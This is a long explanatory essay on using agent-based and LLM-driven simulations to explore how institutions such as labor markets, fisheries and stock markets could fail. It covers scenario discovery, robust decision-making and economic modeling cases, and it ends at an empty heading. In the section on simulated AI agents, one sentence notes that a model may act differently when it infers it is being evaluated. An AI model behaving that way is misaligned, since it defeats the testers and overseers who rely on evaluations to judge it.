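# Exploratory simulation of AI's effects on institutions: finding failure modes without forecasting

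## What simulations of institutions are and how they are used

An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and organizations, such as a labor market, a news system or a regulator. Nobody can run a national labor market twice, once with AI workers and once without, to see what difference they make. Researchers who want to study such a change before it happens simulate a small institution on a computer and vary it. In recent years, many have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to play the people in these simulations. Sometimes the AI systems take part as themselves, because the researchers want to study AI.

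### Agent-based models

Most of these simulations are agent-based models, computer programs in which many actors follow rules and interact to produce the overall outcome. *Tutorial on Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Macal, 2018) divides such a model into agents, the relationships that determine which agents can interact, and an environment. An agent may represent a person, a firm or a machine. It has a state (for a worker, perhaps savings, skills and current job) and rules that determine its action from that state and whatever it can observe. No central authority directs the agents, and each interacts with only a few others at a time.

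The program gives every agent an initial state and then runs in rounds. In each round, it applies each agent's rules in turn and updates the states and the environment. For example, when a worker accepts a job, the worker leaves the pool of job seekers and the vacancy disappears, so the next worker faces a slightly different market. After a fixed number of rounds, or once nothing changes, the program reports the outcomes the researcher chose to measure, such as unemployment or the spread of wages.

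Chance affects several parts of a simulation, such as the initial states and the order in which agents act. One run of the program therefore shows only one of the histories that the rules permit. A number called the seed determines all the random draws in a run. Researchers can reuse a seed to reproduce a run exactly or change it to get another history under the same rules. Ligmann-Zielinska, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Using Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses in Socioecological Agent-Based Models*, treat this randomness as inherent to the method. They propose exploring the whole range of outcomes, partly to find improbable events that would matter a great deal.

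The best-known agent-based model needs no computer. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how far two groups can separate when nobody plans it. Schelling, an economist, set out 35 stars and 35 zeros in a row, in an order taken from random digits. A counter's neighborhood is the four counters on either side of it. If at least half of these neighbors are of its own kind, the counter stays. Otherwise it moves to the nearest gap where the condition holds. With a plus sign for each star, the row begins like this:

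0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 +

The first star is near the end of the row and has only five neighbors. Only one of them is a star, so it has to move. In every nearby gap, it would have at most three stars as neighbors. It moves right past six counters and stops between the eighth and ninth, where two of the four neighbors on each side are stars.

Schelling worked through the row in this way from left to right. At the start, 26 counters did not meet the condition. Their moves caused eight others to stop meeting it, and after a second pass every counter met the condition. The row now consisted of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 counters, and 81.5% of all neighbors were of the same kind, although the rule requires only half. Strictly alternating stars and zeros would also have met the condition for every counter, but the moves don't lead to that arrangement.

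Schelling also played the game on a board of 13 by 16 squares, about a third of them empty, with the eight surrounding squares as the neighborhood. From one starting layout, moving counters in order from the upper left corner produced neighborhoods that were on average 90% of one kind, counting the resident. Working outward from the center produced a more broken-up pattern, in which about four-fifths of neighbors were alike. Like the seed in a computer simulation, the order of moves changes the details, but the separation appears either way. Changing the share of like neighbors that counters need has a much larger effect. Like neighbors outnumber unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when counters need about a third of their neighbors to be like themselves, and by more than 4 to 1 when they need half.

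Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, object that Schelling's model makes segregation look natural and disregards structural racism and redlining, the denial of loans to whole districts. This seems a fair criticism of a careless reading of the model, but less fair to Schelling's article. He set aside organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor at the outset, and allowed that both might deserve attention before the mechanism he modeled. The model shows that mild preferences are enough to separate a population, but gives no evidence that they caused segregation in any actual city.

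### Generative simulations

Social scientists long complained that rule-following agents were too simple to represent people. Schelling's rule fits in one sentence, but no rule that short could describe how a person negotiates a wage. A generative simulation is an agent-based model in which a large language model decides what some or all of the agents do. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works, step by step, in Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind.

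The researcher first writes a persona prompt, which describes in plain language who the agent is, and some starting memories. *Designing Reliable Experiments with Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2024), a guide to Concordia, uses an invented social network called ConnectNet. Its prompt describes the agent as a regular user who likes, shares and comments on posts. The starting memories include statements that users often follow viral trends and that the platform's algorithms favor posts with high engagement.

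During the simulation, whatever the agent observes goes into its long-term memory, which is simply a store of sentences. The whole store would soon be too long for the language model to read at once, so small modules called components retrieve the relevant parts and condense them. One component may cover the agent's identity, another its current plan and, in an economic simulation, another its money. The program joins these short texts together and asks the language model what the agent should do next. Vezhnevets and colleagues write this step as

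$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f(z_t))$$

where $z_t$ is the current text of the components, $f$ is the formatting that joins them, $p$ is the language model's probability distribution over possible replies, and $a_t$ is the action drawn from it. Since the action is a random draw, the same persona in the same situation may act differently in the next run.

The reply states only an intention, for example that Alex makes breakfast. Another part of the program, called the Game Master after the referee in tabletop role-playing games, decides what happens. It holds the state of the shared world, resolves conflicts between actions, and updates quantities such as money, goods or votes. If an agent tries to pay more than it owns, the Game Master can reject the payment. After deciding what happened, it adds a sentence describing the event to its own memory, works out which agents witnessed it, and sends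 them observations for their next decision. The Game Master often uses a language model too, but researchers can use ordinary equations for parts of the job, such as an established model of a financial process.

The ConnectNet memories show how easily a researcher can build a result into a simulation's starting conditions. If the simulated users go on to chase viral posts, the result partly repeats what the researcher typed in. Making the agents sound human doesn't prevent this. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers must make their assumptions about interaction, information and institutions explicit and testable.

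### Predictive and exploratory use

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), by Steven Bankes of the policy institute RAND, distinguishes between two uses of models, and what follows depends on this distinction. Consolidative modeling gathers existing knowledge into a model and treats it as a stand-in for the real system, in order to predict what will happen or how likely it is. Exploratory modeling helps people reason about a system when much about it is uncertain, by running a model under many different assumptions to learn what could happen and which assumptions lead to it.

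Which use is appropriate depends largely on whether anyone can check the model's output against the real system. *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, a university lecture (Doss-Gollin, 2026), treats the prediction of tides as consolidative and adaptation to climate change over a century as exploratory. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) made an earlier version of the argument. It contrasted digital wind tunnels, which engineers can test by experiment, with models of combat, which they can't, because nobody can repeat a world war as an experiment. Bankes calls a run of an untestable model "a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself". The analyst has to establish by other means whether that information applies to the world.

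Predictive and exploratory simulations differ in how they are used, and one program can serve both purposes. Suppose a city's housing office has a computer version of Schelling's board. To predict, the staff survey residents, find that they want about 40% of their neighbors to be like themselves, load the current map of the city, and publish the mix to expect in each district in ten years. To explore, they run the same code with every preference from 10% to 60%, vary the neighborhood size and vacancy rate, and record which combinations end in separation.

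On Schelling's board, segregation climbs steeply as the share of similar neighbors that residents demand rises from about 35% to 50%. This makes the forecast unreliable, because a survey error of a few points could change the prediction from a mixed district to a divided one. For the exploratory study, this steep rise is the main finding. It gives the office a range of preferences to worry about and a reason to measure them carefully, provided that residents do move for such reasons. *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels* concludes from this kind of sensitivity that agent-based models are often better suited to exploring mechanisms than to predicting behavior.

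### Failure modes and how researchers check a model

Exploratory simulation is meant for deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. Researchers can use it to look for failure modes. A failure mode is a specific way an institution can stop doing its job, together with the conditions that produce it. Identifying these conditions is the useful part, and it requires a definite procedure.

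Doss-Gollin teaches it with the decision to raise a house by one meter against floods. The analyst runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, labels each run a success or a failure by a chosen threshold, and uses an algorithm to search for combinations of inputs where failures cluster. In the example, one cluster lies where the sea rises by more than 0.8 meters a century and the storm return period is under 25 years. It contains 71% of the failures, and 82% of the runs inside it fail. A looser condition, a rise of more than 0.4 meters a century with any storm return period, contains 94% of the failures, but only 31% of its runs fail.

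These percentages are shares of runs, not probabilities of a flood. They depend on the ranges from which the analyst drew the inputs and on what counts as failure. A different definition of failure can change which uncertainties matter most. Failure is fairly easy to define for a house, but people may well disagree about whether a market has failed when prices rise too high or only when trading stops.

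Three terms for checking a model are easy to confuse. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended, for example that a star with three like neighbors out of eight moves. According to Larooij and Törnberg, some findings from agent-based models turned out to be caused by software bugs.

Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches known data. The housing office might look for the demand that best reproduces the city's census map. Calibration becomes hard when every agent has its own parameters, and *Future Developments in Geographical Agent‐Based Models* adds that even a perfectly calibrated model of a complex system will diverge from that system over a fairly short time. A good match is also limited evidence that the model has the right mechanism, since a researcher could probably tune a model of redlining to match the same map.

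Validation here means checking that a model is good enough for its intended use. This follows the simulation methodologist Robert Sargent, who ties the accuracy a model needs to its purpose (quoted in Larooij and Törnberg). Bankes used the word more strictly, to mean successfully predicting the real system, and so described exploratory models as unvalidated. Under Sargent's definition, exploratory models can also pass or fail validation, but by different tests. One test in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) is whether a pattern persists across seeds, rewordings of the prompt and different language models.

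### Simulated people and simulated AI agents

In a simulated shop, one language model may play the customer while another runs the sales agent. The customer stands in for a person, while the sales agent may be the same system the shop would deploy. They therefore need different evidence, even though they look alike in the code.

A simulated customer has to be checked against evidence from people. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends comparing simulations of interacting people with results from group experiments that the modelers had not used. It also recommends comparing the spread and the extremes as well as the averages, because simulated samples often vary less than human ones. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a platform that reruns published experiments with language-model agents in place of the participants, found that current agents differ from people in specific ways. *This human study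 did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists other checks, including a comparison of model outputs with 3,200 participants across 16 identities. In one laboratory study it lists, people's success in leading teams of AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their success in leading human teams. That is good evidence for using AI teams to measure leadership, but it doesn't show that such teams vote or shop as people do.

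The sales agent needs to behave in the simulation as it would in the shop, whether or not it resembles a person. *AI Behavioral Science* calls for sampling many answers instead of one, wording the same situation in many ways, recording the exact model version and date, and repeating tests to catch changes that the provider makes without notice. Researchers can test the actual system thousands of times, which is an advantage, but a model may act differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it, and the findings become outdated as soon as the provider replaces the model.

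A study that mixes the two kinds of agent needs both kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a test by Seshadri and colleagues, who gave AI agents retail tasks and compared simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Testing with simulated users underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users also asked more questions than real users and were more polite.

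## The case for exploring possibilities instead of forecasting

AI changes the behavior that past data describe, so forecasts built on those data become less reliable. Experts disagree about which model to use instead, and picking a single best-estimate model hides what they disagree about. Running simulations many times under different assumptions can still reveal how an institution could fail and which conditions lead to each failure.

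### Past data and a changing economy

To forecast employment, an economist estimates from past data how firms respond to wages, demand and new machines, then assumes that those responses will stay the same. AI may change them. When orders rise, a firm that can set up another software agent within an hour has less reason to hire. Students who expect accounting jobs to disappear may never train as accountants, so accountants could become scarce even while AI takes over part of their work. In the 1970s, the economist Robert Lucas made the general argument about economic policy that when the rules change, people adjust, and relationships that held under the old rules can break down.

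How much this matters depends on how far ahead one looks. In RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) grant that extending a trend is the best naive forecast and that many organizations succeed by assuming trends will continue. But they add that breaks in a trend often create the greatest dangers and opportunities. A model fitted to the trend is least useful at those breaks.

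Even an accurate forecast of a total can miss changes within it. With the payroll company ADP, Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson runs a dashboard that covers 4.6 million American workers. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the dashboard shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labor market as a whole looks calm.

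The label "AI-exposed" is disputed. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks or skills that AI can technically perform, not the share of jobs that will be lost. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways of measuring it. Two track how people use the chatbots Claude and Copilot. The others rely on experts' judgments, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. According to Slok, the last three give higher figures because they don't account for whether firms adopt the technology or whether it is worth the cost. The five measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whose jobs people often call the most at risk. A forecaster has to choose one of the measures as an input, and that choice partly determines the forecast.

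### Disagreement about the model

In July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a three-point statement on AI and the economy. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signers. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signers from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right.

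The signers agree on little about what will happen. They say AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and call for research and new institutions, but they give no figures for jobs, wages or growth. Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared the situation to "driving in the fog", and the Nobel laureate Michael Spence said both the size and the timing of the effects were very uncertain.

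The statement is limited evidence because people who sign a call to action are not a random sample of economists, and some of the signers work for AI companies. It supports the claim that the uncertainty is large, but it doesn't mention simulation or support any particular way of dealing with the uncertainty.

A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Even the eight who expected no net change may disagree about what will happen. AI could do little, or it could destroy millions of jobs and create as many elsewhere, and governments would need to prepare very differently for each. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, long a skeptic about AI's effect on productivity, signed the statement and told Guggenheim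 (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10% job displacement within a decade is likely.

*Managing deep uncertainty* (Kwakkel, 2017) notes that people making a decision under deep uncertainty may also disagree about how important the various outcomes are. Two ministers could accept the same projection of cheaper services and fewer clerical jobs but disagree about whether it is a success or a failure, and better data would not settle their disagreement.

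### What a best estimate hides

Suppose half of a government's advisers expect AI to cut clerical employment by 20%, and the other half expect cheaper services to attract so many customers that it grows by 20%. The average forecast is no change. If the government plans for that, it plans for a future that none of its advisers expects. The average also leaves out the most useful thing the advisers could have said, that the outcome depends on how much demand grows when prices fall, which researchers could try to measure.

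Bankes tells a fictional story about an organization that tries to escape such disagreements by building one complete model. Military leaders commission a combat simulation that includes every factor that might matter. It grows to several million lines of code and takes so long to set up that analysts can run only a few cases. Someone occasionally discovers that a small change to an input causes a large change in the outcome, but there are too many inputs to check them all. Each new detail makes the model look more realistic without validating it. Bankes concludes that when experiments cannot validate a model, no conclusion is safe until the analyst has examined alternatives to it.

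Asking experts to agree first doesn't solve the problem. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes reviewed a 1964 Delphi study and found that seven of its eight specific projections for the year 2000 failed to come true as the panel had conceived them. For example, the panel expected regional weather control and mining on the Moon. Eight projections are a small sample, but the method still seems flawed. Experts can often describe many paths a technology might take, but the method pushes them to agree on the most likely one, which they are much worse at judging.

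Running one model many times is not enough either, if all the runs share a questionable structure. World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution for the whole world. It strongly tended to end in collapse. The RAND book traces this to four assumptions: growth is exponential, resources have natural limits, society notices and responds to scarcity late, and overuse lowers the limits further. Economists objected that the model had no prices. In a market, a scarce resource becomes expensive, so people use less of it or find a substitute. Varying the growth rates could not have revealed the effect of this mechanism, because it was missing from the equations. An exploratory study therefore has to vary the mechanisms as well as the numbers. Bankes recommends using several small models for this instead of a single large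 one.

### A simulated fishery

The last premise is that a set of runs can reveal failures even when nobody knows which run resembles the world. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, call this possibilistic rather than probabilistic modeling. Their example is fishing, where official models overestimated the cod stock off Newfoundland before that fishery closed in 1992.

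Edmonds and ní Aodha first let a simulated ecosystem evolve. Plants competed for resources on a grid of patches, then plant-eaters appeared, and then predators. Every run started from the resulting mix of species. The runs differed in their seed and in the number of fish caught per tick, the simulation's unit of time. Edmonds and ní Aodha ran the model 20 times at each catch level, for 1,000 ticks each time.

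Over the last 100 ticks, the average catch was highest at 50 fish per tick. An official who wanted the largest sustainable harvest and saw only the averages would probably choose that level. But at every level above 30, the fish died out in at least one of the 20 runs. The averages don't show this because the surviving runs keep producing large catches.

The individual runs suggest why it happens. The number of fish rises and falls chaotically even when nobody fishes. Fishing creates a danger zone at low numbers, and heavier fishing makes the zone wider. Once the population falls into this zone, the steady catch quickly removes the rest. In longer runs of 5,000 ticks, any amount of fishing left fewer fish than no fishing did, and above 60 fish per tick the population fell catastrophically. At 40 fish per tick, taking fish evenly across the grid and emptying one patch after another had clearly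 different effects on the number of species, but at 20 per tick the effects were similar.

Twenty runs are not many. Suppose that at some lower catch level, no run ends in extinction. If the model's true extinction rate at that level is $p$, the chance of seeing no extinction in 20 independent runs is $(1-p)^{20}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 14%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

If 20 runs produce no failure, the modeler can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Both bounds apply only to the failure rate in the model, not in real institutions.

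Edmonds and ní Aodha say they don't know whether real ecosystems resemble their simulated ones. But they show that, under fairly ordinary assumptions about feeding and competition, a catch that looks best on average can wipe out the fishery. They also find that the total number of fish falls before the collapse. They suggest using simulations to design early-warning indicators like this one, which officials could measure in the real system.

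### Scenario discovery

The fishery results are easy to interpret because the catch level is almost the only thing that changes. A simulated labor market may have thirty uncertain inputs, and a failure may occur only when several of them have particular values at once. Scenario discovery, the method behind the example of the house and the floods, can find these combinations.

The analyst first labels each run as a failure or not, perhaps by whether unemployment stays above 10% for two years. The algorithm then looks for a "box", a set of ranges for a few of the inputs inside which failures are common. The usual choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains all the runs and compares different ways of cutting a thin slice off one end of one input's range. It makes the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats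 this many times. This produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes, and the analyst chooses one.

*A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) lists three measures for making that choice. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. Interpretability depends on how many inputs the box restricts, because long lists of conditions are hard to reason about.

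Suppose an analyst runs a labor-market model 1,000 times and 100 of the runs fail. The algorithm finds a box in which AI agents cost less than a tenth of a worker's wage and retraining takes longer than two years. This box contains 120 runs, of which 90 fail.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{90}{100} = 90\% \qquad \text{density} = \frac{90}{120} = 75\%$$

Only 10 of the 880 runs outside the box fail, or about 1%, so these two conditions account for most of the model's failures.

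Boxes are often less satisfactory than this. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software library, uses 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box that PRIM finds contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%. Its coverage is only about 51%, because the other 44 cases lie outside it. The box also restricts six inputs. An analyst could loosen it to include more cases of interest, but it would then include other runs too.

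Like the flood percentages, these figures are shares of runs and depend on which combinations the analyst chose. If the range for the cost of AI had been twice as wide, and no run in the added half had failed, only about 50 of 1,000 runs would have failed instead of 100, with no change in the actual labor market. Density goes up if the analyst draws more combinations from the worst corner of the box, where AI is very cheap and retraining is very slow. To turn the 75% into a real-world probability, the analyst would have to know how likely each combination in the box is and that the model gets the consequences right. Coverage of 90% likewise means that the box contains 90% of the failures in this set of runs, and does not account for ways to fail that the model leaves out.

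### Robust decision-making

A government with a list of conditions for failure still has to choose a policy. Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers developed, uses the exploration to help make that choice. Analysts usually describe a best-estimate future and look for the policy that performs best in it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) instead recommends testing each policy against many possible futures and looking for one that does reasonably well in most of them.

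Decision-makers first name their goals, the policies open to them and what they are unsure about. Analysts then simulate every policy in every future they have sampled. They often compare the results by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would.

Suppose a labor ministry is considering three retraining policies. The table gives the total cost of each, including lost wages, in billions of dollars for three invented futures.

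| Policy | Little displacement | Gradual displacement | Rapid displacement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Large program now | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Small program that expands on a signal | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |

If the ministry's best estimate is gradual displacement, it will choose to have no program, which costs 4 billion if the estimate is right. If displacement is rapid instead, that choice costs 20 billion, which is 12 billion more than the large program. The small program costs more than the cheapest option in each of the three futures, but never by more than 3 billion, so a ministry that wants to limit its regret would choose it.

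The analysts then use scenario discovery to find out where their provisional policy fails. The small program might fail when displacement is fast and official unemployment figures arrive six months late, so that the signal comes after most of the damage. The ministry could use payroll data for the signal instead, and the analysts would test the revised policy. Kwakkel calls this adaptive planning. From the start, the plan includes the signals to monitor and the changes they would trigger.

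The method still requires value judgments. A ministry that cares only about the highest possible cost would choose the large program, because it costs at most 8 billion, while the small one can cost 11 billion. Either program is a defensible choice based on the same table. Decision-makers have to say what they are trying to avoid, which they can do without agreeing on the odds.

### Objections

Anyone can imagine a disaster, and a modeler with enough adjustable inputs can probably make a model produce one. Exploratory modeling therefore has little value if it only adds to the list of things that could go wrong.

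But a good run shows how a failure follows from assumptions that people already accept. In the fishery, nobody wrote a rule that fish die out at catches below the one with the best average. That result followed from the interactions between species and a constant catch. Bankes argues that models are useful in this way when harmless-looking assumptions have unexpected consequences. He sees the product of the work as an argument that others can inspect. A run supplies one link in that argument by showing what follows from particular assumptions. Someone who disputes the conclusion has to reject an assumption or find an error.

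This reply doesn't defend every simulation. If the modeler tells the simulated traders to panic, the resulting market crash isn't a discovery. World3 is harder to classify. Its assumptions nearly guarantee collapse, but critics could identify them and argue about each one. The objection seems right about any simulated failure presented without a mechanism and conditions that someone could check.

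A second complaint is that exploration still involves prediction. Nobody can run every conceivable combination of inputs, so the analyst keeps only the "plausible" ones, and calling an input plausible is a judgment about how likely it is.

This is partly true. Limiting retraining time to between six months and five years means judging that ten years isn't worth considering. Still, that judgment requires less knowledge than a forecast, because people who disagree about whether one year or four is more likely can both accept the range. Analysts can also start with very wide ranges, find where failures begin, and only then ask whether those conditions are plausible. Experts then have to judge one specific condition instead of the odds of every possible future. But the 1964 panel shows that informed people can badly misjudge what is plausible.

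The most practical difficulty is that a policymaker who receives a list of forty possible failures, but has money for only three safeguards, needs to know which failures are likely. Bankes points out that some decision will be made anyway, even if it is to do nothing, but that doesn't help the policymaker choose which failures to guard against.

Exploration can at least show how likely a condition has to be before it matters. Take the box from the labor-market example, and let $b$ be the probability that real conditions fall inside it. If the model is right, and the runs inside and outside the box are fairly representative, the probability of failure is

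$$P(\text{failure}) = 0.75\,b + 0.011\,(1-b)$$

Suppose a safeguard would prevent the failure entirely and costs a tenth of the damage. It is worth buying if the probability of failure is above 10%, which happens when $b$ is above about 12%. An adviser who puts $b$ at 20% and another who puts it at 60% should both support the safeguard, even though their forecasts differ greatly. A third who puts $b$ at 5% should oppose it. To agree on the safeguard, the three only need to settle whether $b$ is above about 12%.

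When the advisers' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, or two safeguards need the same money, somebody has to judge likelihoods, which exploratory modeling can't do. Edmonds and ní Aodha therefore suggest using it alongside statistical forecasts. The forecasts would estimate a policy's expected outcome, and the simulation would be used to look for ways the policy could go unexpectedly wrong. They knew of no agent-based model that had predicted reliably, though some economic models have since done better than this suggests. Policymakers should use good forecasts where they exist.

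The objection about false comfort is the hardest to answer. If analysts search for failures and find none, officials may conclude that a policy is safe and prepare less than they would have without a model.

A search can miss a failure by chance, as with the 20 runs in the fishery. It can also miss one because there are too many combinations to test. Thirty inputs, each with only a high and a low value, give more than a billion. Testing only the extremes isn't enough, because in a nonlinear model, as Bankes notes, the outcome can jump abruptly somewhere between two values that both look safe. The search algorithm can also miss the best result. PRIM always makes the cut that looks best at that moment, and Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) point out in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* that such a procedure can get stuck with a box that small changes can't improve, even though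 a much better one exists elsewhere. Finally, the model may lack the mechanism that causes the failure, which no amount of searching would reveal. Edmonds and ní Aodha write that there is no general theory of which social mechanisms modelers can safely leave out.

Officials should not treat a simulation that finds no failures as evidence that a policy is safe. A single failing run proves that the model can fail under those conditions, but even a thousand successful runs don't rule out failure under others. Analysts who find no failures should therefore report the ranges, mechanisms and number of random seeds they tried, and whether they searched deliberately for bad outcomes or sampled at random. Officials could use such a report to decide where to look next.

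## What complexity economics has learned from its own models

Complexity economics treats an economy as a population of people, firms and banks that keep adapting to one another. Such an economy may never settle into equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, though standard economic models usually assume that it does. W. Brian Arthur, the economist who named the approach, regards equilibrium as a special case. People seldom know what others will do, so they try strategies and drop the ones that fail, and each change alters the situation for everyone else.

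J. Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley made a well-known case for agent-based models in *Nature* in 2009. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) summarizes their argument that these models can include differences between people, nonlinear interactions and behavior out of equilibrium, which models with a single "representative" household suppress. Farmer and Foley were more cautious about forecasting. *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, a set of slides, quotes them as saying that useful forecasts might be possible in principle, but would be "a huge undertaking" comparable to climate modeling. In 2025, Farmer and Robert Axtell surveyed the field and, according to Jaraiz, documented its growth from a niche curiosity into a serious quantitative tool. Farmer and Axtell build such models themselves, so the individual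 cases they cover are better evidence than their overall verdict.

### Smaller price steps on NASDAQ

In the late 1990s, share prices on the NASDAQ stock market moved in steps, called ticks, of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. NASDAQ was considering one-cent ticks, and a team at the company BiosGroup, including Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin, simulated the change before it happened.

*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a market with one stock, whose true value follows a random path set by the modelers. Investors receive a noisy signal of this value and trade on it or on recent price movements. Market makers, dealers who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, also learn from the flow of investors' orders. Some agents follow fixed strategies, while others learn by trial and reward. When an agent goes bankrupt, an evolutionary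 procedure selects a new strategy to enter the market.

NASDAQ gave the modelers audit records that identified the dealer behind each trade, so they could infer the real dealers' strategies. For some fairly simple strategies, the simulated dealers matched the real ones with a precision of 60–70%.

*Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019) reports the most interesting result: when the simulated market contained many "parasites", prices tracked the true value less well as the tick shrank. Parasites are traders who get ahead of a dealer by slightly improving on the dealer's price. If a dealer offers to buy a share at $20, a parasite had to bid at least $20.0625 under the old tick but can bid $20.01 under the new one. Outbidding the dealer then costs almost nothing extra, so a dealer earns less by working out a good price and posting it.

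The team predicted that this would happen on NASDAQ and that parasitic strategies would become more effective. It also predicted that trading volume would rise by 15% to 600%, that dealers would switch strategies abruptly, and that spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, would cluster more often at particular values. Its sixth prediction was that the effect on investors' wealth would be ambiguous.

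NASDAQ began the change in March 2001. According to Outkin, five of the six predicted outcomes occurred. His 2012 list of confirmed predictions leaves out the one about volume. This is the builders' own assessment, based partly on a study by NASDAQ's economists and described more fully in the *Validation* chapter of their book (Darley and Outkin, 2007).

Some of the predictions were also easier to get right than others. An ambiguous effect on wealth was almost certain to appear, and trading data had already shown abrupt changes of strategy in 1997, when the tick fell from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. The prediction about parasites is more impressive because it was specific, it followed from a mechanism, and NASDAQ's economists reported more traders stepping in ahead of customers' orders. The evidence that prices became less informative was only indirect.

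In the 1990s, researchers and then the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspected NASDAQ dealers of collusion, partly because their spreads clustered. The model's simulated dealers did not collude, but their spreads clustered anyway. Clustering alone therefore can't prove collusion, though the real dealers may still have colluded.

### Leverage and crashes

Falls in share prices have "fat tails", meaning that very large ones happen much more often than a bell curve would imply. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, asked whether borrowing alone could cause this. Their model has one asset with a constant fundamental value $V$. Noise traders buy and sell nearly at random. Ten investment funds buy the asset when its price $p$ is below $V$ and may borrow from a bank to buy more. If $m = V - p$ is the underpricing and $W$ is a fund's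 wealth, the fund holds an amount of the asset worth

$$
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } m < 0\\
\beta m W & \text{if } 0 \le m < \lambda_{\max}/\beta\\
\lambda_{\max} W & \text{if } m \ge \lambda_{\max}/\beta
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\beta$ is the fund's aggressiveness, which differs between funds, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the most leverage the bank allows. Leverage is the value of a fund's holdings divided by its own wealth.

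The third line causes the trouble. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, has borrowed $90 million, and is at a leverage limit of 10. If the price falls by 5%, its holdings are worth $95 million. It still owes $90 million, so its wealth has halved to $5 million and its leverage has risen to 19. To get back to 10, it has to sell $45 million of an asset it considers a bargain. The sale lowers the price further, which can force other funds to sell too. A fund without debt would have bought more or held on.

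When funds could not borrow, price changes stayed close to a bell curve. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) therefore identifies maximum leverage as the model's key parameter. When Thurner and colleagues raised it to 10, the frequency of large falls roughly followed a power law:

$$P(\text{fall} > R) \sim R^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 2.5$$

With this exponent, a fall twice as large is only about 5.7 times rarer, whereas on a bell curve a fall of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. Studies of American stocks typically find an exponent of about 3, which the model produces when maximum leverage is about 7.5. Once funds had reached their limits, ordinary fluctuations in the noise traders' demand were enough to set off the simulated crashes.

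Thurner and colleagues then tried a common safety measure, in which banks lower the leverage limit when prices have recently been volatile. This is prudent for one bank lending to one fund. But when every bank did it and the maximum leverage was between about 7 and 15, more funds defaulted than under a fixed limit, because the banks all demanded repayment when prices were already volatile. This happened even though the adjusted limit was never looser than the fixed one.

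This is a good example of what an exploratory simulation can find: a failure, the conditions for it, and a plausible safeguard that makes it worse. But the paper appeared after the 2008 crisis, so it offers an explanation of crashes and did not forecast that one.

House buyers also borrow against an asset whose price depends on how much everyone else can borrow. The Bank of England has an agent-based model of the UK housing market for studying limits on mortgage lending. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), a paper on software for agent-based macroeconomics, cites related 2025 work by Uluc and coauthors on the effects of prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep lenders sound.

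### Forecasting a national economy

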